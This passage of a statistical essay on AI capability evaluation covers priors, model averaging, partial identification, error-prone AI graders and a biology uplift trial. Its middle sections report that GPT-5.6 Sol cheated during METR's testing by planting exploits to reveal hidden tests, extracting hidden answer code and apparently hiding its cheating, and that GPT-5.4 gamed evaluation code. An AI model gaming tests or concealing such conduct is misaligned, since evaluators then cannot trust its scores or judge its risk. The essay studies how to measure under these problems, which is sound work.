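| Logarithm of the elicited fraction uniform, from 0.3 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Ceiling uniform from 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The last three priors allow the same possibilities, because an elicited fraction f of 0.3 means a ceiling c of 1, and an elicited fraction of 1 means a ceiling of 0.3. Ceilings below 0.50 take up two-sevenths of the range for c, but the corresponding elicited fractions, those above 0.6, take up four-sevenths of the range for f. A flat prior for f makes ceilings near 0.3 about 11 times as likely as ceilings near 1.

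The logarithmic prior is convenient because it is flat in the logarithms of both quantities, but that symmetry is not evidence about how elicited fractions vary. The choice of range also matters, since lowering the smallest allowed value of f from 0.5 to 0.3 doubles the probability of danger (first two rows).

The same problem arises in medicine. Carlotti and Parast (2026), in *A Bayesian Critique of Rank-Based Methods for Surrogate Marker Evaluation*, study whether a quick measurement, such as a blood test, can stand in for a slower clinical outcome. Each patient receives either the treatment or the control, so no data show how results under the two are correlated. They suggest a prior that is uniform over all possible tables of correlations among their four variables. This prior gives any single correlation a 69% chance of falling between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas a flat prior on that correlation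 would give 50%. They stress that the choice of prior is crucial because its effect never disappears.

### How often the averaged intervals contain the truth

A prior can be wrong and still give better intervals than ignoring the problem. Gustafson and Greenland tested this by examining how often a laboratory's 95% intervals would contain the truth over a long series of different studies. They simulated surveys of 500 people in which some did not respond. The unidentified quantity was the difference between non-responders and responders in the log-odds of having a condition. One method assumed this difference was zero, while the other averaged over a uniform prior from −2 to 2, which allows the odds to differ by a factor of up to about 7 in either direction.

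| True differences across the simulated surveys | Intervals containing the truth, assuming no difference | Intervals containing the truth, averaging over the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −2 to 2, as in the prior | 42% | 95% |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 67% | 100% |
| Uniform from −3 to 3 | 30% | 80% |
| Uniform from −1 to 3 | 40% | 84% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 71% |

The averaged intervals had an average width of 0.28, compared with 0.11 for the narrow ones. They contained the true value at the stated rate when the prior matched reality, and did much better than the narrow intervals when it did not.

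An evaluator who reports a score as though it were the ceiling is like the researcher who assumes no difference. Averaging over a prior should help her too, if the prior does not exclude the true value. If the elicited fraction were 0.4, the ceiling would be 0.75, but an evaluator whose prior began at 0.5 would report an interval of about 0.27 to 0.63, which misses it. More attempts would only make her more confident in the wrong range. A prior with a thin tail below 0.5 would be safer than one that stops there.

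### Giving an assumption a probability of holding

Some analysts prefer to put a definite probability on the usual assumption and spread the rest over the alternatives. Gustafson illustrates the method with an HIV survey of 787 people, in which 699 tests were negative, 52 were positive and 36 results were missing. If the missing results resemble the others, the estimated prevalence is about 7.0%. If the share of positives among them could be anything from 0 to 1, the average estimate is about 9.1%.

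If each model starts with half the weight, Bayes' theorem gives a 79% probability to the assumption that the missing results resemble the others. The data appear to favour this assumption by 3.73 to 1, although no data could test it. Gustafson explains that the two models had different priors for the share of results that are missing, which the data do reveal. One prior treated all shares as equally likely, and the other gave little probability to very small ones. Only about 5% of the results were missing, so the first prior fitted better. If half the results in a large survey had been missing, the same calculation would have favoured the other model by 3 to 2.

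An evaluator can make the same mistake with two candidate values of f, the elicited fraction. Suppose she gives 0.75 and 0.5 equal weight, and for each assumes that the ceiling is uniform from 0 to 1. The success rate is then uniform from 0 to 0.75 under the first value and from 0 to 0.5 under the second. A rate near 0.30 is 1.5 times as likely under the second, so the weight on 0.5 rises to 60% and stays there however many attempts follow. If she had used the same prior for the success rate with both values, the weights would not have changed.

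Model averaging can still be worthwhile. In Gustafson's calculations for very large surveys, if the assumption held half the time, giving it a 50% prior probability reduced the typical error by 16% compared with never using it. If the assumption never held, the typical error rose by 12%.

Kim, Bhattacharya and Bradley (2026), in *A Subjective Bayesian Approach to Address Unchecked Assumptions in a Causal Analysis*, designed a mixture that avoids the misleading update. They call it AMUA, short for Adjusted Model for Unchecked Assumptions. It is meant for studies that estimate the effect of an exposure without a controlled experiment, which depend on four assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One of these is that no unrecorded influence affects both the exposure and the outcome. If w is the analyst's probability that all four hold, then

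posterior = w × (posterior if the assumptions hold) + (1 − w) × (prior if they fail).

Kim and colleagues build the model so that the data have the same probability under both parts, which keeps w at whatever value the analyst chose. They then look for the minimum belief, the smallest w at which the conclusion survives:

1. Choose a grid of values for w.
2. Draw a large sample from the mixture at each value.
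3. Find the 95% highest-density set for the effect, which consists of the most probable values that together contain 95% of the probability.
4. Report the smallest w for which this set excludes zero.

They applied the method to air pollution and COVID-19 deaths in about 3,100 US counties. In the simplest model, one more microgram of fine particles per cubic metre was associated with about 8% more deaths, and the minimum belief was 0.95. Adjusting further for the counties' characteristics lowered it to 0.93. Both thresholds are demanding, because if the four assumptions were independent and each had a 95% chance of holding, all four would hold with a probability of only 0.81. In models that allowed for similarities between neighbouring counties, the set included zero even when w was 1.

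The minimum belief in the assumptions depends heavily on the prior for the case where they fail. In the running example, suppose the assumption is that f is 0.75, and the evaluator wants at most a 5% chance that the ceiling exceeds 0.50. If f is otherwise uniform from 0.5 to 1, the evaluator must be at least 75% sure of the assumption. The figure rises to 88% if f is otherwise uniform from 0.3 to 1, and to 93% if the ceiling is uniform over that range. The original method would require an even higher minimum, because the second part of its mixture does not use the data. An evaluator should still use the data in that part, since a score of 0.30 remains a lower bound on the ceiling even if the assumption about f is wrong.

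Greenland (2010), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, objects more generally to mixtures that put a large probability on one exact value. He considers a prior that gives a 50% chance to a disease prevalence of exactly 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly. He argues that no real evidence could support one value so strongly without distinguishing among the others. The same objection applies to a prior that puts a large probability on an elicited fraction of exactly 0.75, because any reason to believe in 0.75 is also a reason to believe in 0.74. A smooth prior centred on 0.75 would describe the belief better. Mixtures suit assumptions that really are either true or false, such as the assumption that a developer did not train a model on the test's tasks.

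### Growth curves that agree about the past

The forum reanalysis of METR's data shows how averaging works in a forecast. Its author tried four trends for how the ability of AI models rises with their release date: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The four fit equally well. They differed by at most about 6 points on a standard score for predicting left-out observations, and the average squared error of their predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four.

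Of the four curves, the one that levels off almost never reaches a time horizon of one month, while the other three eventually pass any length. As an illustration, the author weighted the quadratic and the power law equally and got an average date of about April 2031 for the 80% horizon to reach 125 years. The straight line alone gave a date about 1.7 years later than that average, so giving it a third of the weight would delay the average by roughly seven months. Including the curve that levels off would leave no average date, because there would be some probability that the horizon never reaches 125 years.

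A METR staff member objected that some of the shapes would poorly fit data going back to 2019. The author then added the older models and found that the scores differed by even less, at most about 3 points.

Analysts commonly make each curve's weight proportional to the exponential of its score. A gap of 6 points then gives odds of about 400 to 1, and a gap of 3 points gives about 20 to 1. These odds are uncertain because the scores contain sampling error, and they changed twentyfold when the author added old models that provide little information about the future. A more important problem is that the score measures how well a curve predicts observations from the period it was fitted to. Two curves that coincide until today and separate tomorrow would have identical scores even with perfect data on every model released so far, so their relative weights would remain whatever the analyst had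 assumed. Unlike the elicited fraction, the shape of the trend will become observable as new models arrive.

The author's two definitions of the 80% horizon gave very different lengths. The typical horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at tasks drawn at random. Suppose that tasks of one length come in three equally common kinds, on which a model succeeds 98%, 80% and 20% of the time. That length is the typical horizon, because the model succeeds 80% of the time on the middle kind. But its average success rate across all three kinds is only 66%, so the marginal horizon must be shorter. At 50% the two definitions agree, because easy and hard tasks then balance.

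In the reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Because of this spread, the typical 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 21 minutes, while its marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes. The choice between the typical and marginal definitions mattered much less for the 125-year forecast, because both horizons grow at a similar rate. The typical definition gave an average date of June 2030, less than a year before the marginal one.

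The author first claimed that METR reports roughly the typical horizon, but withdrew this after METR's staff replied that their method comes closer to the marginal one. Barry had built another Bayesian model using the same marginal definition. It put recent models' 80% horizons at about twice METR's figures, while the reanalysis put them far below METR's figures. Barry suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

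With one recorded time per task, the data can't easily separate those errors from real differences, and the author accepted that estimates of 80% horizons depend mostly on the prior. AI coding assistants chose the priors in the reanalysis, and the author judged them reasonable. Priors chosen this way may be good enough for quantities the data identify well, but they are a weak basis for a tenfold disagreement.

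### Where a prior for the elicited fraction could come from

Gustafson and Greenland suggest building a prior from earlier studies or from investigators' own views. In one of their simulations, a badly centred prior gave 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 80% of the time. With data from earlier studies, that rate rose quickly towards 95%. The improvement was slower when most effects were negligible and a few were large. Even after 100 earlier studies, the intervals were 44% wider than intervals based on the true distribution. Elicited fractions may well follow a similar pattern, with many models close to their ceilings and a few far below.

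A developer could assemble the equivalent of earlier studies by recording each model's score at release and the best score that anyone later achieved with the same class of effort. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio of the first score to the second is 0.53. These ratios are upper limits on the elicited fraction because somebody may find a better method, whereas the simulated studies measured their targets directly. Suppose the developer uses the recorded ratios to set a uniform prior from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that the ceiling in the running example exceeds 0.50 is then 0.33. If the true fractions are all 0.1 lower, the probability is 0.67.

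Past models may also be a poor guide to new ones. Gustafson and Greenland warn against treating studies from different years as interchangeable when there is a trend. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratio would have been badly wrong for Claude Opus 5, which scored near the maximum on the same benchmark with a simple scaffold.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, guidance from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a broader estimate, equating the improvement from elicitation techniques with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. AISI attributes the figure only to "research", without naming the study or its date, so it is hard to know which models, tasks and techniques the estimate covers.

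Using this estimate as a prior also requires knowing how much the success rate would rise with extra training compute. The table assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds a constant amount to the log-odds of success, starting from the score of 0.30.

| Added log-odds per tenfold increase in compute | Ceiling if elicitation is worth 5 times the compute | Ceiling if it is worth 20 times the compute | Elicited fraction |
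|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.79 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 to 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.47 to 0.35 |

Both ceilings are below the threshold of 0.50 with the smallest effect of compute and above it with the largest. The estimate therefore cannot supply a prior until someone has measured this effect on similar tasks. The estimate also covers gains over some starting point, and an evaluator who has already used good tools and prompts has achieved part of those gains. Counting that part again would make the ceiling too high.

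Expert judgement could fill some of these gaps. Experts can take account of how much work went into the test and how the model failed, which no general ratio reflects. But they rarely learn the true ceiling, so they get little feedback on whether their past estimates were too high or too low. Developers' own staff also have an interest in the answer. It would help to ask outside experts for their distributions before the score is known, and to publish each distribution as well as the average.

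### The case for and against averaging

The main argument for averaging is that a developer needs weights to make a decision. The developer has to release the model or hold it back, and a list with one ceiling of 0.40 and another of 0.60 does not settle which. Sosa and colleagues formalise this argument. If a person's preferences between uncertain options satisfy five axioms of consistency, their beliefs must follow the rules of probability. The only decision rule compatible with the axioms is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its consequences weighted by their probabilities. On this view, a developer who declines to state a prior still needs one, because the final choice will give more weight to some values of f than to others.

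Critics can reject the fifth axiom, which requires every uncertain event to be exactly as likely as some standard event, such as drawing a red ball from an urn of known contents. An evaluator who has seen flat priors give answers from 0.20 to 0.71 may be unable to say whether a dangerous ceiling is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn that is 40% red. Defenders can answer that she still has to decide, and that a rough probability is better than none. This seems right about the decision, but she need not present the rough probability as a finding of the test.

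Averaging is also more practical when there are many unknowns, because an analyst can draw a few thousand random combinations from the prior and summarise them together instead of analysing every combination of fixed values. But the prior must also describe how the unknowns are related. Suppose that the share of the ceiling the model reached and the share of successes the grader recorded are each uniform from 0.75 to 1. The chance that their product falls below 0.6 is about 2% if they are independent and about 10% if they always rise and fall together.

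The most serious objection is that a single number doesn't show the assumption behind it. A 20% chance of a dangerous ceiling looks the same whether it comes from hundreds of earlier models or from somebody's decision to start the range at 0.5. Repeating the test would give about 20% again, which could easily be mistaken for confirmation. The average can also be a value that the evaluator has ruled out. With equal weight on elicited fractions of 0.75 and 0.5, the average ceiling is 0.50, although the evaluator is certain that the true ceiling is either 0.40 or 0.60.

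Publishing the prior and posterior for f side by side would partly answer this objection, because readers could see that the test had not changed the distribution. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the result with the assumptions taken as true, the reasons for the alternative prior, the results over a grid of weights, and the minimum belief. Greenland would treat every such analysis as part of a sensitivity analysis, in which a single model gives only an example of what one might plausibly infer. He thinks the prior implied by a fixed value is usually implausible, because justifying it would take far more knowledge than anyone has. Comparing several smooth priors is therefore better than comparing several fixed values, though the evaluator still has to choose which priors to include.

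Sometimes no prior is defensible, perhaps because the model is the first of its kind or experts disagree completely. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) offers an alternative for analysts who find a prior too hard to specify or contrary to their purpose. They can estimate the set of values that the data and stated assumptions allow, without assigning probabilities to the values in it.

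## Reporting the whole range that the data allow

An evaluator without a defensible prior can still report the identified range, which contains every value of the ceiling compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Economists call this approach partial identification. Charles Manski developed much of it from the late 1980s onwards, often for surveys that some people had not answered. He starts with the range that the data alone imply, then adds assumptions one at a time, the most believable first, and reports how much each one narrows the range.

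### The ceiling under successively stronger assumptions

In the running example, the model succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts. If we ignore sampling uncertainty, the ceiling must be at least 0.30, because the evaluator's own set-up reached that rate, and at most 1. Every value in this range is possible, since any ceiling c fits the data if the elicited fraction is 0.30 / c. The range depends on the scores being correct and on the evaluator's set-up belonging to the class of effort in question.

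| Assumption added | Identified range for the ceiling |
|---|---|
| None about elicitation | 0.30 to 1 |
| Nobody could complete a quarter of the tasks on the test machine | 0.30 to 0.75 |
| The elicited fraction is at least 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| It is at least 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| It is at least 0.75 | 0.30 to 0.40 |

An evaluator could verify the claim about impossible tasks by inspecting the machine, but even with that claim, the threshold of 0.50 is well inside the range. The upper end falls to the threshold only if the evaluator assumes that the elicited fraction is at least 0.6, which is also the tipping point in the sensitivity analysis. Assuming a fraction of at least 0.75 is weaker than assuming exactly 0.75, so it gives a range rather than the single figure of 0.40.

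Further testing can refute an assumed floor by ruling out every value in its range. For example, if a second team achieved a success rate of 0.42, that would rule out every ceiling in the last row.

### The range and the interval around it

Even unlimited attempts with the same score would leave the identified range of 0.30 to 0.40. With only 200 attempts, the evaluator doesn't know either end exactly. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.24 to 0.36. Dividing its upper end by 0.75 gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.48 around the whole range. With 20,000 attempts, that interval would shrink to about 0.29 to 0.41.

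An interval can be slightly narrower if it has to contain only the true ceiling rather than the whole range. Manski and Guido Imbens pointed out in 2004 that the true value cannot be close to both ends of a wide range at once, so sampling error can exclude it on only one side. In the example, this interval is about 0.25 to 0.47.

No statistical method can produce a useful upper limit without an assumption about elicitation. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a similar result for AI graders of unknown accuracy. For a method's 95% intervals for the true share of positive cases to be valid whatever the graders' errors, they must run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples. Similar reasoning applies to the ceiling. A ceiling of 1 is consistent with any success rate, so a valid 95% interval must include 1 in at least 95% of tests. Any method that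 reliably gives a lower upper limit therefore relies on an assumption about elicitation, even if the evaluator hasn't noticed it.

### Missing outcomes

Manski's simplest case is a yes-or-no result that is missing for some people. In Gustafson's HIV survey of 787 people, 36 results were missing. The prevalence among those surveyed would be 6.6% (52/787) if all 36 were negative and 11.2% (88/787) if all were positive. The width of this range equals the share of missing results, so a larger survey with the same share missing would have a range just as wide. The single estimate of about 7% assumes that the results are missing at random, meaning that the missing ones resemble the others.

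A run in which a model cheats also has a missing outcome. The evaluator sees that the model exploited a flaw in the test, but not whether it would have solved the task by permitted means. Suppose that the model cheated in 20 of the 140 failures in the running example. The success rate by permitted means is then between 0.30 (60/200) and 0.40 (80/200). Discarding the 20 runs gives 0.33 (60/180). If the elicited fraction is at least 0.75, the ceiling may be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.53, and the evaluator can no longer rule out a ceiling above the threshold.

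### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR met this problem on a much larger scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts a score improvement as cheating if it comes from exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

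METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways. Each amounts to an assumption about what the model would have done in the cheating runs if it had followed the rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Implied assumption | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | It would have failed every time | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | It would have succeeded as often as in its other runs on tasks of that length | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
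| Count as successes | It would have succeeded every time | over 270 | – |

The standard interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes the estimates from both other treatments. Its upper end is eight times its lower end, while the highest estimate in the table is about 24 times the lowest. In this evaluation, the choice of scoring rule mattered more than sampling uncertainty did under the standard rule.

Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in its other runs, which is doubtful. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, it would have succeeded less often, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high. If it cheated because the shortcut was quicker than work it could have done anyway, 71 hours may be too low. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on extending the curve from shorter ones.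 The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Ordinary sampling uncertainty can be large too. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Adding long tasks would narrow such an interval, but the scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol would still give different estimates if the model cheated on the new tasks as often as on the old ones.

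A better remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, which would fill in some of the missing outcomes. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so stating the rules more clearly might help. The elicited fraction would remain unidentified even if the model never cheated.

### When cheating is itself the ability in question

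An evaluator might count cheating as success for a different reason. If the feared harm is an attack on computer systems, a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown part of the relevant ability, and no data are missing. But METR was assessing automated AI research here, and copying a hidden answer shows little about whether the model could have done the work.

Even for cyberattacks, a horizon of over 270 hours would be a poor measure, because METR's human times are for completing the tasks as intended. A task that takes a skilled person ten hours might have a loophole that the same person could exploit in ten minutes, and a model that used it should get credit for only ten minutes' work. An evaluator interested in exploits would need to time people on the exploits.

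### Whether the extreme scores give the extreme horizons

With a simple success rate, counting every missing outcome as a failure gives the lowest possible value, and counting every one as a success gives the highest. A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, so these extremes do not always give its lowest and highest values. In Barry's reanalysis of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, extra successes on short tasks lowered the horizon.

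In a hypothetical test, a model makes 100 attempts at four-minute tasks and 100 at four-hour tasks. It solves 90 of the short ones honestly, cheats on nine and fails one. It solves 60 of the long ones honestly, cheats on ten and fails 30. With only two task lengths, METR's curve passes exactly through both success rates, so the horizon is easy to calculate.

| Cheating on short tasks | Cheating on long tasks | 50% horizon (hours) |
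|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | 10.1 |
| Success | Success | 10.1 |
| Success | Failure | 5.9 |
| Failure | Success | 52 |

The horizon is the same whether an evaluator counts all the cheating as failure or all of it as success, but the identified range runs from 5.9 to 52 hours. An evaluator who compared only those two rules would wrongly conclude that the cheating made no difference.

A condition shows which runs push the horizon in which direction. For an ordinary logistic fit and a small change in the results, an extra success on a task of length t raises the estimated horizon h only if

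1 + (log h − m) × (log t − m) / s² > 0,

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the logarithm of task length. Both give most weight to attempts whose outcome the curve finds hardest to predict. (The weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success.) For a strong model, h is usually above this average length, so a success on any task longer than average raises the horizon, while a success on a sufficiently short one lowers it. In the invented test, with all cheating counted as failure, the change comes at about 15 minutes.

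To find the true range, an evaluator should therefore also refit the curve with cheating on long tasks counted as success and cheating on very short ones counted as failure, and then the other way round. METR's summary does not give the results for these mixed cases or the distribution of cheating across task lengths. The jump from 11.3 to over 270 hours suggests that the cheating on long tasks had the larger effect on the estimate, in which case the two figures are probably near the ends of the range, though they are not guaranteed to be its limits.

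### What METR concluded

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

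In partial-identification terms, METR used an assumption from outside the test to dismiss the upper part of the range. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would have been far above both. The judgement seems reasonable, but the trend it relies on is weak evidence about a single model, since one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend. The benchmark scores it also relies on are more direct evidence, provided that the model didn't cheat on those benchmarks too, but METR's summary doesn't list the scores, so readers can't check them.

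OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the summary before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The scoring rule may have mattered for an earlier OpenAI model too. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* puts GPT-5.4's horizon at about 5.7 hours with exploits counted as failures and about 13 hours with them counted as successes. If those figures are right, GPT-5.4 ranks below Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, under the first rule and above it under the second. The figures may be unreliable because the article is AI-generated, takes them from results "shared by an observer", and wrongly describes the horizon as the time a model can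 work on its own. METR added GPT-5.4 to its results page in April 2026, but the text of the page gives neither figure.

### Graders that make related mistakes

All these scoring rules apply only to detected cheating. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model tried to cover its tracks. If it hid its cheating on some long tasks, METR counted those runs as genuine successes, and the horizon by permitted means could be below 11.3 hours.

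Chen and colleagues show how to obtain a range when the graders are AI models with imperfectly known error rates. Let r be the true share of successes and w the share that the grader marks as successes. Suppose that checks against human judgements show that the grader recognises at least a share a of true successes and at least a share b of true failures. Then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ r ≤ w / a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. The upper limit holds because the marked successes must include at least a × r. The lower limit holds because they can include at most all the true successes plus a share 1 − b of the true failures.

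If an AI grader marked the 60 successes in the running example, with a at 0.8 and b at 0.9, the true success rate would be between 0.22 and 0.375. Even with an elicited fraction of at least 0.75, the ceiling could be as high as the threshold of 0.50, and sampling uncertainty would raise it above that.

Adding graders does not solve the problem by itself. If nobody has checked the graders' accuracy, their answers could be unrelated to the truth, and r could be anything from 0 to 1 however many of them agree. Older methods avoided this by assuming that graders make mistakes independently, which is hard to believe of language models because they share much of their training data.

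Chen and colleagues' own example shows how badly the assumption of independent mistakes can fail. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and experts had judged 65% of the responses toxic. Each model wrongly flagged between 13% and 15% of the harmless responses. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have flagged about 0.3% of the harmless responses. All three actually flagged 4.3%, about 16 times as many.

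Chen and colleagues used each model's own error rates to place the toxic share between 0.50 and 0.71. When they kept only the number of votes for each response, and not which model cast each vote, the range widened to between 0.35 and 0.73. When they kept the separate votes but allowed for uncertainty in the measured error rates, the range was 0.47 to 0.74. They had only vote counts for another 28,194 responses, and the range for those was 0.55 to 1. Evaluators who use several AI graders should therefore store every grader's verdict, which takes almost no extra storage.

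The range is only as reliable as the measured error rates. A grader that catches 80% of cheating in an older model's transcripts may catch much less in those of a new model that is better at hiding it. Sometimes this decline will be detectable because no value of r is compatible with all the assumed error rates, but a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

### Belief and plausibility

A range can also describe the strength of the evidence about a claim. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that analysts report two numbers, belief and plausibility, alongside a probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

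Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack one. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share among the sides seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 reflects the unseen sides, and more rolls would not reduce it if nobody looked at the results.

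Suppose that in the running example an expert states that the elicited fraction is at least 0.75, the evaluator considers the expert 60% reliable, and there is no other evidence. If the expert is reliable, the ceiling is at most 0.40. If not, the statement carries no information. Belief in a ceiling above the threshold is therefore 0, and its plausibility is 0.4. With a prior, the evaluator would have had to divide that 0.4 between danger and safety.

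The method is less clear when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a critic, whom the evaluator considers 30% reliable, says that the elicited fraction is at most 0.5, which implies a ceiling of at least 0.60. The expert and the critic can't both be right, yet multiplying their reliabilities gives that combination a weight of 0.18. Yager's rule treats the 0.18 as ignorance and gives danger a belief of 0.12 and a plausibility of 0.58. Dempster's rule removes the 0.18 and scales up the rest, which gives 0.15 and 0.49. Both rules require independent sources, so they would overstate the evidence if the expert and the critic had read the same transcripts.

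Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give varied and sometimes strange results, and that when evidence conflicts, belief and plausibility may not be limits on a probability at all. An identified range, by contrast, always contains the truth if the stated assumptions hold. Lohn's formula for recovering a probability divides the belief in danger by the total belief in danger and safety. With the expert alone, it gives zero, which is clearly too low when the plausibility is 0.4. Belief and plausibility are useful for showing how much of a judgement rests on ignorance, but the reliability figures are as much a matter of opinion as any prior.

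### Are the ranges too wide to use?

Critics of partial identification object that its ranges are often too wide to guide decisions, and the running example supports this objection. Without an assumption about elicitation, the range for any score below 0.50 runs from that score to 1, so it includes the threshold. A developer who accepted only this range could never conclude that a model is safe, although they could conclude that one is dangerous.

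Manski replies that a wide range accurately describes what the data establish. Stronger assumptions give narrower answers but make them less credible, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for precise conclusions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. He also values the widest range as common ground, because people who disagree about every further assumption can still accept it.

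The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation supports him on reporting. A reader given only 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40, would not have known that another treatment of the same runs gave over 270 hours. A wide range can still be informative. If a developer had set the threshold at a six-hour horizon, all three of METR's estimates would be above it, although the standard interval extends slightly below it. If the threshold were 40 hours, the verdict would depend on how cheating was treated, and a dispute about the model could focus on that.

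His reply is less convincing on evidence that makes some values unlikely without excluding them. An evaluator who has read the transcripts may think an elicited fraction of 0.4 improbable, but an identified range must either include 0.4 on the same footing as 0.9 or exclude it. A floor of 0.75 likewise treats 0.74 as impossible, which no evaluator believes. Reporting the range for several floors, as in the table for the running example, makes the cut-off less arbitrary. It also discourages readers from taking the middle of a single range as the best guess. The middle of 0.30 to 1 is 0.65 and the middle of 0.30 to 0.40 is 0.35, but the 60 successes fit both values equally well.

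## Carrying a trial's result to other models and other people

An evaluator who knew a model's elicitation ceiling exactly would still not know how much the model helps a person do the same work in a laboratory. A randomised trial measures that help directly by assigning people at random to work with or without AI and comparing the two groups' results. Evaluators often call the difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify the study design, the direction of the effect or the estimand (the exact quantity researchers want to estimate).

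Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a trial identifies the effect of AI on its own participants, with the models and tasks it used. A judgement about danger depends on the effect on other people, who may use later models and must complete a longer series of steps. Applying the trial's result to them, which statisticians call transport, requires assumptions that the trial's own data cannot fully test.

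### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the staff gave no technical instructions. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

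| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The last row compares five people with four, and Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the interval for the difference runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. At least for these novices and models, this is good evidence against the rise of about 22 points that the team assumed when choosing the sample size.

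The result is poor evidence that AI made no difference, because a doubling of the completion rate lies well inside the interval. The team calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, and here they are also compatible with a sizeable benefit or harm.

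Some other results suggest a benefit. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group, a significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both results are weaker than they look, because leaving out people who stopped attending partly undoes the random assignment, and the 22 steps involve the same people, so they provide far fewer than 22 separate pieces of evidence.

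### What the Bayesian estimate adds

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model because so few people had finished the core tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

In outline, the model sets the log-odds that a given person succeeds at a given task to

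a + s + g,

where a reflects how easy the task is, s is the person's skill, and g is the effect of AI on that task, which is zero for the internet group. Each task has its own g, but the model treats all five as draws from one distribution. This is partial pooling. It pulls each task's estimate towards the average, most strongly where there are few successes. A person's skill s is the same on every task, so the model can learn about it from all five results.

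The narrower question about a "typical" task has an answer only because of further assumptions:

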